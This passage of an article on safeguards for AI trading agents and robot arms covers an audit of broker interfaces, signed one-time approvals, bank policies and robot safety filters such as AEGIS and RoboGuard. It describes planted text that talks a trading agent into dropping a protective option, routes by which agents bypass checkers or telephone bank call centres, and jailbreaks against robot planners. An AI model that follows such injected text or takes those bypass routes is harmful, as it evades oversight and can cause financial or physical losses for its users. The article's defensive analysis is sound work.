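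The count of ten systems with a limit outside the model overstates how common such checks are, because six of the ten come from the hand-picked group. Among the other systems that can place orders, 4 of 15 have such a limit. The audit also counts mandatory human approval as a limit. Two of the three brokers it counts, Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, are included because a customer has to approve every order, but unbounded loss is still possible at both. An order that has lost the option meant to cap its loss can look to the customer like a routine way to collect a small premium.

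The third broker is tastytrade. Its MCP server accepts an order only with a token from a trial run of the same order, which expires after 60 seconds. The token helps against careless errors because it proves that the order is the one the agent previewed. But the same agent requests and redeems it, so it doesn't prove that anyone else has looked at the order. According to the audit's evidence, this token is the server's only built-in gate for orders, so tastytrade should probably have received partial marks under the audit's own scoring rule. That would reduce the ten to nine.

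Webull's MCP server contains checks that limit the value and quantity of an order, but neither of the two functions that validate option orders calls them. A reviewer who found these checks in the code might assume they run. Submitting an oversized option order on a practice account would show that they don't.

None of the 26 systems enforces a check on who wrote the text its model reads, and none compares market data with an independent source. Eight instruct the model to be careful about sources, but an attacker who can write into the model's input can also argue against that instruction. Wang and Saxena add that the planted text can be true. For example, an attacker could persuade the agent to drop a protective option by pointing out that it rarely pays out. A filter for lies or hidden commands would miss this, but a checker can calculate how much the resulting order could lose. This is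 a strong argument for checking the order itself, though a cap on order size isn't enough because a manipulated order can stay within the cap.

The popular systems did not enforce the most safeguards. Two projects, one with no stars and one with three, each enforce eight safeguards outside the model, while no broker interface enforces more than three. One of the two, alpaca-options-agent, reverses the usual roles by having fixed rules choose and fully specify each trade, which the model can only decline.

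Wang and Saxena audited documents and did not attack any running system. One person scored the first systems, a language model helped score 13 added later, and no second person repeated the scoring. Because the audit assumes the most permissive settings, Robinhood is among the 17 systems without a mandatory human step, even though Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* confirms that approvals are on by default. The audit shows what these systems permit but does not measure how often anything goes wrong, and Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent.

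### Making the check unavoidable

A builder should begin by listing every route by which a command can reach the motor or the venue, including those that the proposer isn't supposed to use. Some are easy to forget:

- A trader can type an order on the broker's website, and a technician can move the arm with the teach pendant.
- An amendment can raise an approved order from 100 shares to 10,000, and a speed setting can make an approved motion faster.
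- A backup gateway, an account at another broker or a laptop plugged into the robot controller can offer a second connection.
- An order stored at the broker can trigger days later, and a program stored in the robot can start when a sensor changes.
- A person can carry out a request. Some agents have telephoned bank call centres, according to an Axios report cited in IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

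The builder then has to close each route, send it through the checker or cover it with a limit further along. The teach pendant has to work even when the checker is down, so the safety controller should limit the arm's speed whenever the pendant is in use. A firm should always be able to cancel an order, because a checker that blocks cancellations can stop the firm from withdrawing mistaken orders.

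Only the checker should hold the credentials that the venue or the robot controller accepts. The agent gets a different credential that only lets it submit proposals to the checker. On a robot, the joint controller can accept only motion commands authenticated with the checker's certificate, or the checker's computer can be the only one wired to it. When a firm adds a checker to an existing trading system, it also has to revoke the old keys, because a key forgotten in a configuration file on the agent's computer would still let the agent send orders directly to the venue.

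If one component approves an action and another carries it out, the approval has to apply to that exact action, once, for a short time. The checker can do this with a digest, a short fingerprint of the action that changes if any field changes:

```
# In the checker
approve(action):
    if not within_limits(action, read_current_state()):
        return REFUSED
    return sign(checker_key,
                digest  = sha256(encode(action)),
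                id      = new_random_id(),
                expires = now() + lifetime)

# At the gateway or robot controller
execute(action, approval):
    refuse if signature of approval is invalid
    refuse if approval.digest != sha256(encode(action))
    refuse if now() > approval.expires
    refuse if mark_as_used(approval.id) fails    # already used
    send(action)
```

The encoding has to include every field that affects the outcome. For an order, that means the account, symbol, side, quantity, price limit and order type. For a robot, it means the starting joint angles as well as the target, because a motion to the same target can be safe from one position and hit an obstacle from another. The gateway marks the approval as used before it sends the action. If it crashes between the two steps, the action doesn't happen, which is usually better than happening twice.

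How long a check's result stays valid depends on how fast the situation can change, so the result for a motion near a person must expire much sooner than the result for a small order in a heavily traded stock. A human reviewer may need a minute to read an order, in which case the checker should test the order again just before sending it.

tastytrade's token already ties a short-lived permission to one order. What it lacks is an independent issuer. Wang and Saxena recommend sending the confirmation through a channel that the agent doesn't control, such as the broker's phone app, and showing the maximum loss as the broker has calculated it.

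### What financial firms chose in 2026

Coinbase enforces its limits on its own servers, where neither the prompt nor the agent can change them. A customer can cap the value of a single order and the total value of all orders in any 24 hours. The server checks every new or edited order against both caps and refuses any order it can't value. A cap of zero pauses all the agent's orders, but cancellations always go through.

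The caps don't apply to closing a position, to automatic exits attached to an order, or to conversions and transfers between the customer's own portfolios. No cap exists unless the customer sets one, and a market order can cost more than the estimate Coinbase checks. Coinbase recommends isolating the agent in its own portfolio, but this works only for ordinary crypto trading. US futures, which are riskier, have less protection because they trade only in the customer's default portfolio.

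The Paypers also describes an "auto-stop", which halts the agent's trading once a portfolio has lost a set percentage, until the customer turns trading back on. The customer changes these settings after logging in with a password and a second factor. An agent that controls a browser where the customer is already logged in might still reach the settings.

Robinhood's main safeguard is a separate account for the agent. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's accounts but can place trades only in this one. This limits the damage an agent can cause, with no need to assess individual orders. For stock orders within the account, *Trading with your agent* lists one function that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places it.

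A separate account limits the loss to its balance only if its orders can't create larger debts. Wang and Saxena found that Robinhood doesn't offer agents borrowing or uncovered options. The customer also has to watch the balance, because it can grow. Lobstar Wilde had its own wallet, but the wallet came to hold far more than Pash had put in.

Charles Schwab and JPMorgan Chase began by prohibiting AI agents from logging in with a customer's password, a policy that both firms and Citigroup stated in October 2026. A bank's systems can't distinguish such an agent from the customer, so the bank can't apply rules for agents to it. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that the agent has all of the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record. Wells Fargo instead rewrote its terms to let customers use agents at their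 own risk.

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm blocks major agents ten to twenty times a week. He takes the low number as a sign that people aren't ready to trust AI with their accounts, according to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. The number could also be low because Schwab misses most agents, since it includes only those the firm detected.

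Schwab is replacing the route it closed with a controlled one. In October, IBTimes UK described the planned connection as unable to start transactions. Charles Schwab says the pilot does allow trades, but only on accounts enabled for thinkorswim, its trading platform. JPMorgan allows less access. Outside tools can read balances through approved data services such as Plaid but can't move money or pay bills, and the bank has given no date for direct access. From January 2027, its terms will also treat whatever an agent does with a customer's access as authorized by the customer. This determines who bears the loss if an agent gets past the block, but doesn't prevent the agent from acting.

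### Combining the places

A builder who can include only one checker should put it at the last point they control before the motor or the venue, because a limit there applies to the most routes. That limit can only be crude, because the drive or gateway lacks information such as whether an object is a knife or which kind of ether the customer wanted. Most systems therefore need a few fast, simple limits at the end of the path and richer checks upstream, where that information is available.

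The simple limits should need little data and almost no judgment. For a robot, they might cover speed, reach and the scanner-measured distance to a person; for a trading account, they might cover order value, the daily total and permitted products. Upstream checks can use camera images, the planned path or the purpose of a trade. These checks will make more mistakes and change more often, which is tolerable because the simple limits still bound the damage.

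More layers also mean more false refusals and more settings to maintain, and layers that share a sensor or a price feed can fail together. If any layer refuses a command, no other layer should override the refusal, and approval by an earlier layer should never loosen a later layer's limits.

Limits are more useful if they widen toward the end of the path. Suppose the strategy code refuses orders above $1,000, the order system refuses those above $2,000, and the gateway refuses those above $5,000. In normal operation, the gateway never has to refuse an order for its size. If it does, either both earlier checks failed to stop the order or the order bypassed them, and someone should find out which before trading continues.

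## Checking robot motion before it reaches the motors

The checker node shown earlier passes a motion if the function `within_limits` returns true. The simplest version compares commands with fixed numbers. Position limits keep each joint within its range or the gripper inside a box around the workspace. Speed limits cap how fast the joints or the gripper may move. Force limits cap the motor torque, or stop the arm when a sensor in the wrist measures too much force. These tests need only a few comparisons and no camera, and they catch gross errors such as a joint angle in degrees where the controller expects radians.

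### What fixed limits miss

Like the speeding car near the wall, an arm can obey every fixed limit and still be unable to stop in time. Suppose an arm has a speed limit of 1.5 m/s, and its gripper is moving at 1.2 m/s toward a glass bottle 0.30 m away. The gripper is inside its box, below its speed limit and touching nothing. If the arm can brake at $a = 2$ m/s², its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{1.2^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.36 \text{ m}$$

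so it hits the bottle at about 0.5 m/s even if it starts braking immediately. The wrist sensor reacts only after contact. A lower speed limit would help, but a gripper that has to stop within 2 cm can't exceed 0.28 m/s, and a fixed limit would impose that speed in empty space too.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) calls a set of states a "safe set" only if, starting from any of them, the robot can avoid failure at all future times. Finding a safe set is easy, because an arm that never moves stays in one, but finding one large enough for the robot to do its job is hard.

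### The parts of a safety filter

A safety filter checks continuous motion and changes an unsafe command instead of only refusing it. Its monitor predicts whether the robot is about to leave the safe set, its fallback keeps the robot inside, and its intervention rule determines when and how far the filter departs from the proposed command. According to Hsu and colleagues, a perfect filter would pass every command that keeps the robot in the largest possible safe set. Computing that set is rarely practical for a real arm, so most filters use a smaller one and intervene earlier than necessary.

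A builder must also decide which disturbances the filter should withstand. A robust guarantee covers every disturbance within stated bounds, for example any payload up to 3 kg. A probabilistic guarantee allows a small chance of failure, which Hsu and colleagues consider acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but troublesome for a self-driving car. Both guarantees hold only under the conditions the builder assumed.

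### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture pairs the proposer with a trusted controller that is simple enough to verify. A monitor compares the robot's state with the region from which the trusted controller can still recover. The proposer has full control as long as the state is well inside this region. If the next step could take the robot outside, the trusted controller takes over. It returns control only when the state is well inside again, because otherwise the two controllers might alternate many times a second.

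For the gripper, the trusted controller could brake the arm to a stop. The model could then move the arm at full speed until the remaining gap barely covered the stopping distance, at which point the controller would brake hard. The system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot works on the same principle.

The builder needs to know the recovery region, which shrinks with a heavier payload or weaker brakes, but not how the model works. The trusted controller replaces the whole command, so the model loses control even when a small correction would have been enough.

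### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function supports smaller corrections. It is a function $h$ of the robot's state that is non-negative when the state is safe. If the gripper must keep 0.10 m clear of the bottle, $h$ can be the distance to the bottle minus 0.10 m. At a distance of 0.30 m, $h = 0.20$ m. The filter then requires

$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the builder picks. If the gripper heads straight for the bottle at speed $v$, then $\dot{h} = -v$, and the condition becomes $v \leq \alpha h$.

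With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the cap is $2 \times 0.20 = 0.4$ m/s, so the filter cuts a request for 1.2 m/s to 0.4 m/s. The cap falls as the gripper gets closer. If the gripper always moves at the cap, the remaining distance is $h = 0.20\,e^{-2t}$, which is 2.7 cm after one second and 0.4 cm after two, and never reaches zero.

Real commands have several components, and the filter should change them as little as possible. At each step, it solves

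$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x, u) \geq -\alpha h(x)$$

with $x$ as the state, $u_{\text{des}}$ as the proposed command and $u$ as the command to send. This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves small ones in milliseconds or less. If the model asks for 1.2 m/s toward the bottle and 0.5 m/s to the side, the filter sends 0.4 m/s and 0.5 m/s. The sideways motion doesn't reduce $h$, so it passes unchanged.

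A larger $\alpha$ lets the robot move faster near obstacles, but the arm must be able to brake hard enough to match. With $\alpha = 5$, the cap at $h = 0.20$ m is 1.0 m/s. An arm that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop from that speed, so it ends up 5 cm inside the required clearance. The guarantee fails even though the command passed the filter's check, because the formula assumes that the arm can change speed instantly.

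To find out whether a given $\alpha$ suits an arm, compare the stopping distance from the cap, $(\alpha h)^2 / 2a$, with the gap $h$. The arm can stop in time only if

$$h \leq \frac{2a}{\alpha^2}$$

For $\alpha = 5$ this holds only at gaps up to 0.16 m. For $\alpha = 2$ it holds up to 1 m, and beyond that the fixed limit of 1.5 m/s keeps the arm slow enough to stop. Alternatively, the barrier can include braking distance by using $h - v^2/2a$. At 1.0 m/s this gives −0.05 m, so the state counts as unsafe, but the filter then has to control acceleration instead of speed.

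### Predicting whether the robot can still stop

A predictive filter tests the stop directly. In a simple version, the filter does the following at each step:

1. It simulates the proposed command for one control step.
2. It simulates the fallback, such as full braking, from there to a standstill.
3. It compares the whole simulated path with the obstacles.
4. If the path is clear, it sends the command and stores the stopping motion. If not, it runs the stopping motion stored at the previous step.

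The robot always has a tested stop available if it starts with one and the simulation is accurate. More elaborate versions use optimization to search for a command that still leaves a safe stop and is as close as possible to the proposed one.

Suppose the filter runs 20 times a second, so each step lasts 0.05 s. The gripper travels $0.05v$ during the step and $v^2/4$ while braking, and the sum may not exceed 0.20 m. The highest allowed speed is therefore 0.8 m/s. The filter allows twice the speed that the barrier rule does with $\alpha = 2$, and it avoids the breach that $\alpha = 5$ allowed.

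Moving obstacles make prediction harder. At 0.8 m/s, the step and the stop together take 0.45 s, and a hand moving toward the gripper at 1 m/s covers 0.45 m in that time. The filter has to assume a top speed for the hand. If that speed is too low, the robot may stop too late, and if it is too high, the robot will hardly move near people.

Reachability analysis computes in advance every state from which a safe stop remains possible under any disturbance within given bounds. For the gripper moving along a line, these are the states with $v^2/2a \leq h$. The calculation grows very quickly with the number of joints. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for the angle and speed of one joint, but $10^{28}$ points for seven joints. Builders therefore apply reachability analysis to simplified models or to one planned motion at a time.

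| Method | What it needs | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Commands and joint measurements | A few comparisons |
| Simplex | A trusted controller and its recovery region | A quick test at each step, with most of the work in advance |
| Barrier function with a quadratic program | A smooth $h$, obstacle shapes, a motion model and braking limits | A small optimization at each step, about 0.4 to 11 ms in the systems below |
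| Predictive filter | A motion model, a stopping motion and bounds on how obstacles move | A simulation or larger optimization of the whole stop at each step |
| Reachability analysis | A motion model and bounds on all disturbances | A very large calculation in advance, then a lookup |

All methods except fixed limits depend on knowing where the obstacles are. The calculation so far took the bottle's position as given, but a robot has to get it from cameras.

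### AEGIS and the SafeLIBERO benchmark

Training a model to avoid obstacles by itself has had limited success. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a simulated benchmark, found that more varied training data made models safer, but they still produced poor trajectories and misread instructions.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead left the model unchanged and added a barrier-function filter, AEGIS, after it. The model was π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, and it controlled a simulated Franka Panda arm at 20 Hz. AEGIS first gives the instruction and a camera image to a separate vision-language model, which identifies the most dangerous obstacle. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth cameras turn it into a cloud of points. AEGIS encloses the cloud in the smallest possible ellipsoid and represents the end-effector (the gripper assembly at the end of the arm)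 as a second ellipsoid. The barrier function measures the gap between the two ellipsoids.

To test it, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They selected 16 tasks from four suites (Spatial, Goal, Object and Long) and added an obstacle to each. At Level I the obstacle is near the target object, and at Level II it blocks the path. The two levels give 32 scenarios, each with 50 randomized attempts, or 1,600 episodes in total.

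They ran the benchmark in two settings. In one, the model could only shift the gripper, and in the other, it could also turn the gripper.

| Setting | Collision-free episodes, without → with AEGIS | Completed tasks, without → with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting only | 18.7% → 77.9% | 50.9% → 68.1% |
| Shifting and turning | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |

The filter made the robot more successful as well as safer. Without it, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object the arm was supposed to pick up. The filter took 0.356 ms per step, about 1/47 of the time the model needed. The 0.356 ms covers only solving a quadratic program with a single constraint, not locating the obstacle. Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a real arm but present the results as a video, without success rates.

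The simulation used $\alpha = 10$, which would permit 2 m/s at a gap of 0.20 m. This works because the simulated arm is slow. Its motion model turns a command $u$ into a speed of $0.2u$ m/s, so no axis exceeds 0.2 m/s if commands lie between −1 and 1. The guarantee could easily fail on a faster arm with the same $\alpha$.

Hu and colleagues prove that the end-effector will not hit the obstacle, but collisions still occurred in 22% and 31% of the episodes. The theorem assumes that AEGIS has identified the right obstacle and that both ellipsoids enclose what they represent. In practice, the vision-language model sometimes names the wrong object, or the detector gets the obstacle's location wrong. AEGIS also discards the 20% of points farthest from the point cloud's center to remove stray measurements, which can cut off part of the real obstacle. The theorem covers only the end-effector, so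 the elbow or forearm can still hit something.

### Moving obstacles and the rest of the arm

AEGIS finds the obstacle with a vision-language model that is too slow to run at every step. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, get the same information from π0.5 itself. Like other transformers, π0.5 has many attention heads, which weight parts of the input by relevance. One head reliably gave the most weight to the object the arm was about to pick up or the place where it would put the object down. Their filter, KNOWS, reads this head at every step to find the target and treats everything else as an obstacle, while a tracker updates the positions. If no object clearly stands out, KNOWS treats the whole scene as obstacles.

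The KNOWS paper adds a third level to SafeLIBERO in which an obstacle moves into the robot's way for 1.5 seconds. It compares KNOWS with an AEGIS-like filter, built for the comparison, that got the exact obstacle position at the start but no updates. On average across the four suites, the arm collided in 71% of episodes with this filter and in 27% with KNOWS. When the obstacles stood still, the arm collided in 21% of episodes with the filter and in 27% with KNOWS.

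KNOWS takes 49.3 ms per step on a workstation with two large graphics cards, just within the 50 ms available at 20 Hz. Image segmentation takes 19.3 ms of that, the quadratic program 11.4 ms, and reading the attention head less than 1 ms. KNOWS protects only the end-effector. The KNOWS paper describes the barrier as a practical margin, not a formal certificate, because the method uses a simplified test for separation between two ellipsoids.

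Other groups extended the filter to the rest of the arm. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that its filter cut collisions with moving hazards from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes. With AEGIS, collisions occurred in 35.7% of episodes. Task success was 62.9% without the paper's filter and 61.4% with it, which was not a significant difference.

In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) cover the whole arm and any object it holds with 679 sample points. They compute a barrier function for the entire workspace by solving Poisson's equation, which also describes the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls are all at zero degrees. The function is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space between them. One update takes 6.5 ms on a 3 cm grid but 262 ms on a 1 cm grid, so they use the coarse grid for the workspace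 and a small fine grid around the task, which together take 8.5 ms.

In their tests, VLPSA raised the share of collision-free episodes from 23.1% to 91.2%, while AEGIS reached 73.0%. Much of VLPSA's lead came from protecting the held object, since its figure was 76.7% without that object's sample points. But AEGIS completed more tasks, 68.1% against 55.5%. The share of tasks completed without a collision was about the same, at 54.4% for AEGIS and 52.1% for VLPSA. VLPSA mostly turned task completions that involved a collision into collision-free failures, which is worthwhile near a person but perhaps not when the robot could only hit a cardboard box.

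Collision rates from different papers are hard to compare because researchers count collisions differently. SafeLIBERO's evaluator counts an episode as a collision if the added obstacle moves by more than 1 mm. *WBAG* (2026), which also protects the whole arm and the held object, counts a collision if any object that the task doesn't require the robot to touch moves by more than 1 cm. The multi-link study reported a collision rate of 27.3% for its filter, but 13.2% when it counted only recorded contact between the robot and the hazard. The simulator also introduces errors because its simplified shapes can touch while the visible objects are still apart. Wilkinson and colleagues found that 89% of apparent collisions were certainly real for the unfiltered model, but only 41% were with VLPSA.

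### Correcting the motion while the model generates it

All these filters correct a command after the model has finished it. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a method that corrects actions while the model is still generating them. The model, π0.5, starts with random numbers and refines them in ten passes into a sequence of ten future actions. After each pass, the method predicts where these actions would take the gripper. If any predicted position violates the barrier condition, the method calculates the smallest correction to the whole sequence and returns the corrected sequence to the model for the next pass. The calculation takes less than a millisecond. The model can then adapt the rest of the motion to the detour, and the gripper can start to turn while the obstacle is still some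 distance away.

On SafeLIBERO, this gave 82.8% collision-free episodes and 81.6% task success. English and colleagues compare these results with those of AEGIS, which achieved 77.9% and 68.1% when the model could only shift the gripper. The largest gain was on the Long suite of multi-part tasks, where success rose from 43.8% to 76.8%.

Part of the new method's gain may come from better information and longer episodes. It took obstacle positions from the simulator, whereas AEGIS had to find them in camera images. Its episodes also seem to have had a higher step limit. Hu and colleagues ended episodes in the Object suite after 300 steps, but English and colleagues report averages of up to 484 steps for tasks in that suite.

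The method also has to run inside the model, so a company that buys a model as a closed service can't add it. Like safety training, it improves what the proposer suggests but doesn't replace a separate check of the finished command.

### Filtering or replanning

The main objection to safety filters is that they can block a motion but can't find a better route. In the gripper example, if the model keeps commanding a motion straight at the bottle, the filter slows the gripper until it stops safely in front of the bottle, and the task is never completed. The filter doesn't steer the gripper sideways because the closest safe command to "straight ahead" is "straight ahead, but slower".

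*Continuous-Time Safe Planning and Control for Agile Quadrupeds* (2026) reports this in a walking robot, comparing its own planner with a barrier-function filter from earlier work. Among stationary obstacles, the filter failed in 11 runs, all because the robot ran out of time. Doubling the time limit to 80 seconds let only three of those runs succeed, so in the other eight the robot was stuck.

*SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) cites the Long suite, where a robot arm needs a detour for each part of the task. π0.5 completed 46.3% of these tasks with AEGIS and 54.3% without it. Xu and colleagues argue that each intervention stops an unsafe motion but doesn't steer the arm back toward its goal, and that these setbacks add up.

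Other tests of the same suite don't consistently support this argument:

| Test on the Long suite, stationary obstacles | Success without a filter | Success with an end-effector filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, shifting only | 35.8% | 43.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, shifting and turning | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, rerun of AEGIS | 39.5% | 45.0% |
| Park and colleagues, AEGIS-like filter with exact obstacle data | 52.8% | 54.3% |

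Each figure comes from about 400 episodes, so a difference below roughly 7 points could easily be chance. Only the two differences reported by Hu and colleagues are larger than that, and they are in opposite directions. The three AEGIS figures differ by 2.5 points, while the results without a filter differ by more than 18. Whether AEGIS appears to help or harm therefore depends mostly on how well the model did without it, which depends on the allowed motions and the definition of success.

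The filter's design also matters. VLPSA, which protects the whole arm, completed 53.0% of the long tasks, compared with 39.5% without a filter. KNOWS completed 42.0%, about 11 points fewer than the unfiltered model in the same tests. Wilkinson and colleagues concede part of the objection. In the Object suite, VLPSA reduced success from 49.5% to 39.0%, and some failures occurred when the arm would have needed a longer plan to get around an obstacle while holding an object.

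Xu and colleagues propose a system, SAFEHARNESS, that replans instead. A language model that writes robot control code first draws a route as a series of waypoints. Ordinary code outside the language model then rejects any route that brings the gripper or its load within 12 cm of an obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The language model has to keep drawing routes until one passes. If the arm gets stuck or comes closer to the obstacle than planned, it stops, and the language model plans again from there. A separate routine chooses which side to grasp the object from, so that the gripper doesn't hit an obstacle beside it.

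With GPT-6 Astra as the language model, SAFEHARNESS completed 81.2% of SafeLIBERO tasks and avoided collisions in 91.9% of episodes. Without the route and grasp checks, the same agent completed 50.0% of tasks and avoided collisions in 34.4% of episodes, even though its prompt included an instruction not to touch the obstacle. On a real arm, a version with the older GPT-5.5 completed 65% of 40 trials and avoided collisions in 82.5%.

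The comparison with AEGIS is less conclusive than the comparison with the unchecked agent. Xu and colleagues ran 10 episodes per scenario instead of 50, and allowed up to 900 steps. Their successful runs on the Long suite took about 700 steps on average, whereas Hu and colleagues ended episodes in that suite after 550. Under that limit, many of the successes would have counted as failures. The AEGIS figures are the ones Hu and colleagues published, so AEGIS did not have the extra steps.

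A small change to the quadratic program offers a compromise. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the model's predicted actions to find out whether its path is blocked. If so, their method lays out one route to the left of the obstacle and one to the right, and scores both for clearance, progress and length. It then adds a second term to the objective:

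$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 + \lambda \|u - u_{\text{route}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x, u) \geq -\alpha h(x)$$

Here $u_{\text{route}}$ points to the next waypoint on the better route, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the gripper is pulled toward that waypoint. The barrier condition is unchanged, so a bad route can waste time but can't loosen the safety limit. The closest command to "straight ahead" now includes some sideways motion.

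The measured benefit so far is small. The share of tasks completed without a collision rose from 47.2% with AEGIS to 49.7%, a difference of 8 episodes out of 320 that could be due to chance. The share rose from 41.3% to 55.0% in the Object suite but fell from 73.8% to 67.5% in the Goal suite.

A robot can use both a filter and a planner. In SAFEHARNESS, a language model draws routes and separate code checks them. This code examines a whole route, while AEGIS examines a single command, and if it rejects the route, the model proposes another. But it tests the route against the scene as the cameras last recorded it, and GPT-6 Astra can take seconds between movements. If a worker reaches into the tray after the arm has started moving, a fast filter near the motors has to slow or stop the arm. The planner can then look for a way around the worker's hand.

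## Checking what a robot's task means

Some harmful motions don't involve a collision. A filter that only prevents collisions would allow an arm to carry a full cup of water 20 cm above an open laptop, although a small jolt could spill water and ruin the laptop. A robot can also lay a knife at the edge of a kitchen counter without hitting anything, and the knife becomes dangerous only when a child reaches up.

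In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested safety filters on a real robot arm that people steered by remote control over a desk with a laptop and books. When the gripper was empty, a collision filter prevented every violation of the safety constraints. When it held a cup of water, the arm violated a constraint in 41.9% of time steps with the collision filter and 59.4% without any filter. A filter that also took into account what the objects were eliminated these violations.

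### One rule from words to motion

The rule "never carry liquid above electronics" shows how such a filter works and where each step can fail.

The first step is to find and name the objects. Brunke and colleagues' system takes 50 to 200 images with depth information and divides each one into separate objects. It merges the views of each object into a cloud of points, which it labels with the closest match from a fixed list of categories. The system could label a tablet computer as a tray or miss it altogether. The resulting map also goes out of date if someone moves an object, and in the experiments only the robot moved things.

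The system then decides which objects the rule covers by using a language model, GPT-4o, instead of a list of electronics. It gives the model the held object, one object from the scene and a relation such as "above", and asks whether the combination is unsafe. It repeats the question several times and takes the majority answer. For a cup of water and a laptop, this produces the rules that the cup must not be above the laptop, must approach it with caution and must stay upright. But the system needs the information that the cup contains water, which a camera may not provide if the cup is opaque.

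On a test set of more than 50 constraints, this method found 99% of the correct ones, but only 60% of the constraints it produced were correct, and the rest were unnecessary restrictions. When the researchers asked for all constraints in a single prompt, the figures fell to 78% and 29%. They had adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so the method may do worse in an unfamiliar home.

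The system then represents "above" as a shape. It copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth surface around both, which creates a forbidden column over the laptop. If the cameras missed part of the laptop, the column is too narrow.

Finally, a barrier-function filter of the type described in the previous section runs 45 times a second to keep the gripper out of the column. In one demonstration of caution, the filter let the gripper approach the boundary only a quarter as fast. The rule to keep the cup upright is weaker. The filter minimizes tilting but sets no hard limit on it, so it can still tilt the cup if the other constraints leave no better option.

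The zero violations cover only constraints that the system itself generated, so they show that the filter enforced those constraints but not that they were the right ones.

### Testing a plan with temporal logic

Brunke and colleagues' filter checks one command at a time. A checker that receives a whole plan can test the order of the steps as well, and temporal logic is a notation for such rules. The rule about liquid becomes

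$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{carrying liquid} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{above electronics})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", the arrow means "implies" and $\neg$ means "not". Another operator, $\mathbf{U}$, means "until". The formula $\neg\,\text{lift cup}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{lid closed}$ prohibits lifting the cup before its lid is closed. A list of banned actions can't express this, because lifting the cup and closing the lid are both allowed.

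Software can convert such a formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the plan step by step and changes state. Suppose the plan is to pick up a full cup, move it over the laptop and put it on a shelf. Picking up the cup puts the automaton in the state "carrying liquid". The next step puts it in the state "violated", which it can't leave, so the checker rejects the plan before the arm moves. A plan with the same steps but a dry sponge instead of the cup would pass.

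RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, uses a language model to write these formulas. The model receives general rules such as "do not harm humans", a list of the robot's functions, and a map of the objects and regions around the robot. It never receives the user's instruction, so a manipulative instruction can't influence it directly. An automaton then tests the plan against the formulas, and if the plan fails, RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies them.

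The researchers tested RoboGuard mainly against requests for harmful behavior that were disguised to get past the planner's safety training. In simulation, the most effective method succeeded in 92.3% of attempts against the unprotected planner, compared with 2.3% when RoboGuard checked its plans. Even attackers who could read RoboGuard's internal state succeeded in only 5.2% of attempts. RoboGuard also allowed all the safe tasks, but these consisted of finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, so they provide little evidence of how often it would refuse a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one.

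Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always returns a plan that satisfies the formulas, so the failures came from the formulas. Some tests, for example, required the model to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. The map can be wrong too. In one test, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraint until the robot discovered a person.

That delay was harmless because the robot was still exploring. But if the robot puts the knife down while the child is in another room, a rule that takes effect only when a child appears comes too late. The rule has to govern where the robot puts the knife, even when no child is in view.

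### Rules written in advance

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, let people write the rules directly. Each rule states an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if all of them hold. In their notation, the rule about liquid could look like this:

```
rule @no_liquid_above_electronics
trigger move
check
    holding_liquid
    path_crosses_electronics
enforce stop
end
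```

Besides stopping, a rule can ask the user for approval, carry out a predefined action or have the language model reconsider. A programmer has to supply the functions for the two conditions, so the rule can fail if `path_crosses_electronics` returns the wrong result.

The AgentSpec paper includes a similar rule against pouring, with a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. The robot stops if it is about to pour onto anything else. This protects even an unfamiliar gadget, whereas a list of forbidden electronics would protect the gadget only if it were on the list. The rule's mistakes are mostly false refusals, such as refusing to fill a new birdbath because nobody has added it to the list.

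Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on household tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. Without rules, the agent carried out between 15% and 79% of the dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, and none in the tenth, liquid and spill damage. With rules, it carried out none in any category, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks, so the results are weak evidence of how well AgentSpec handles hazards that nobody has described.

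Checking the conditions took 1.11 ms on average, while the agent ran for 9.82 seconds per task. The pouring rule compares the target object with a list, so the 1.11 ms doesn't include finding that object in a camera image.

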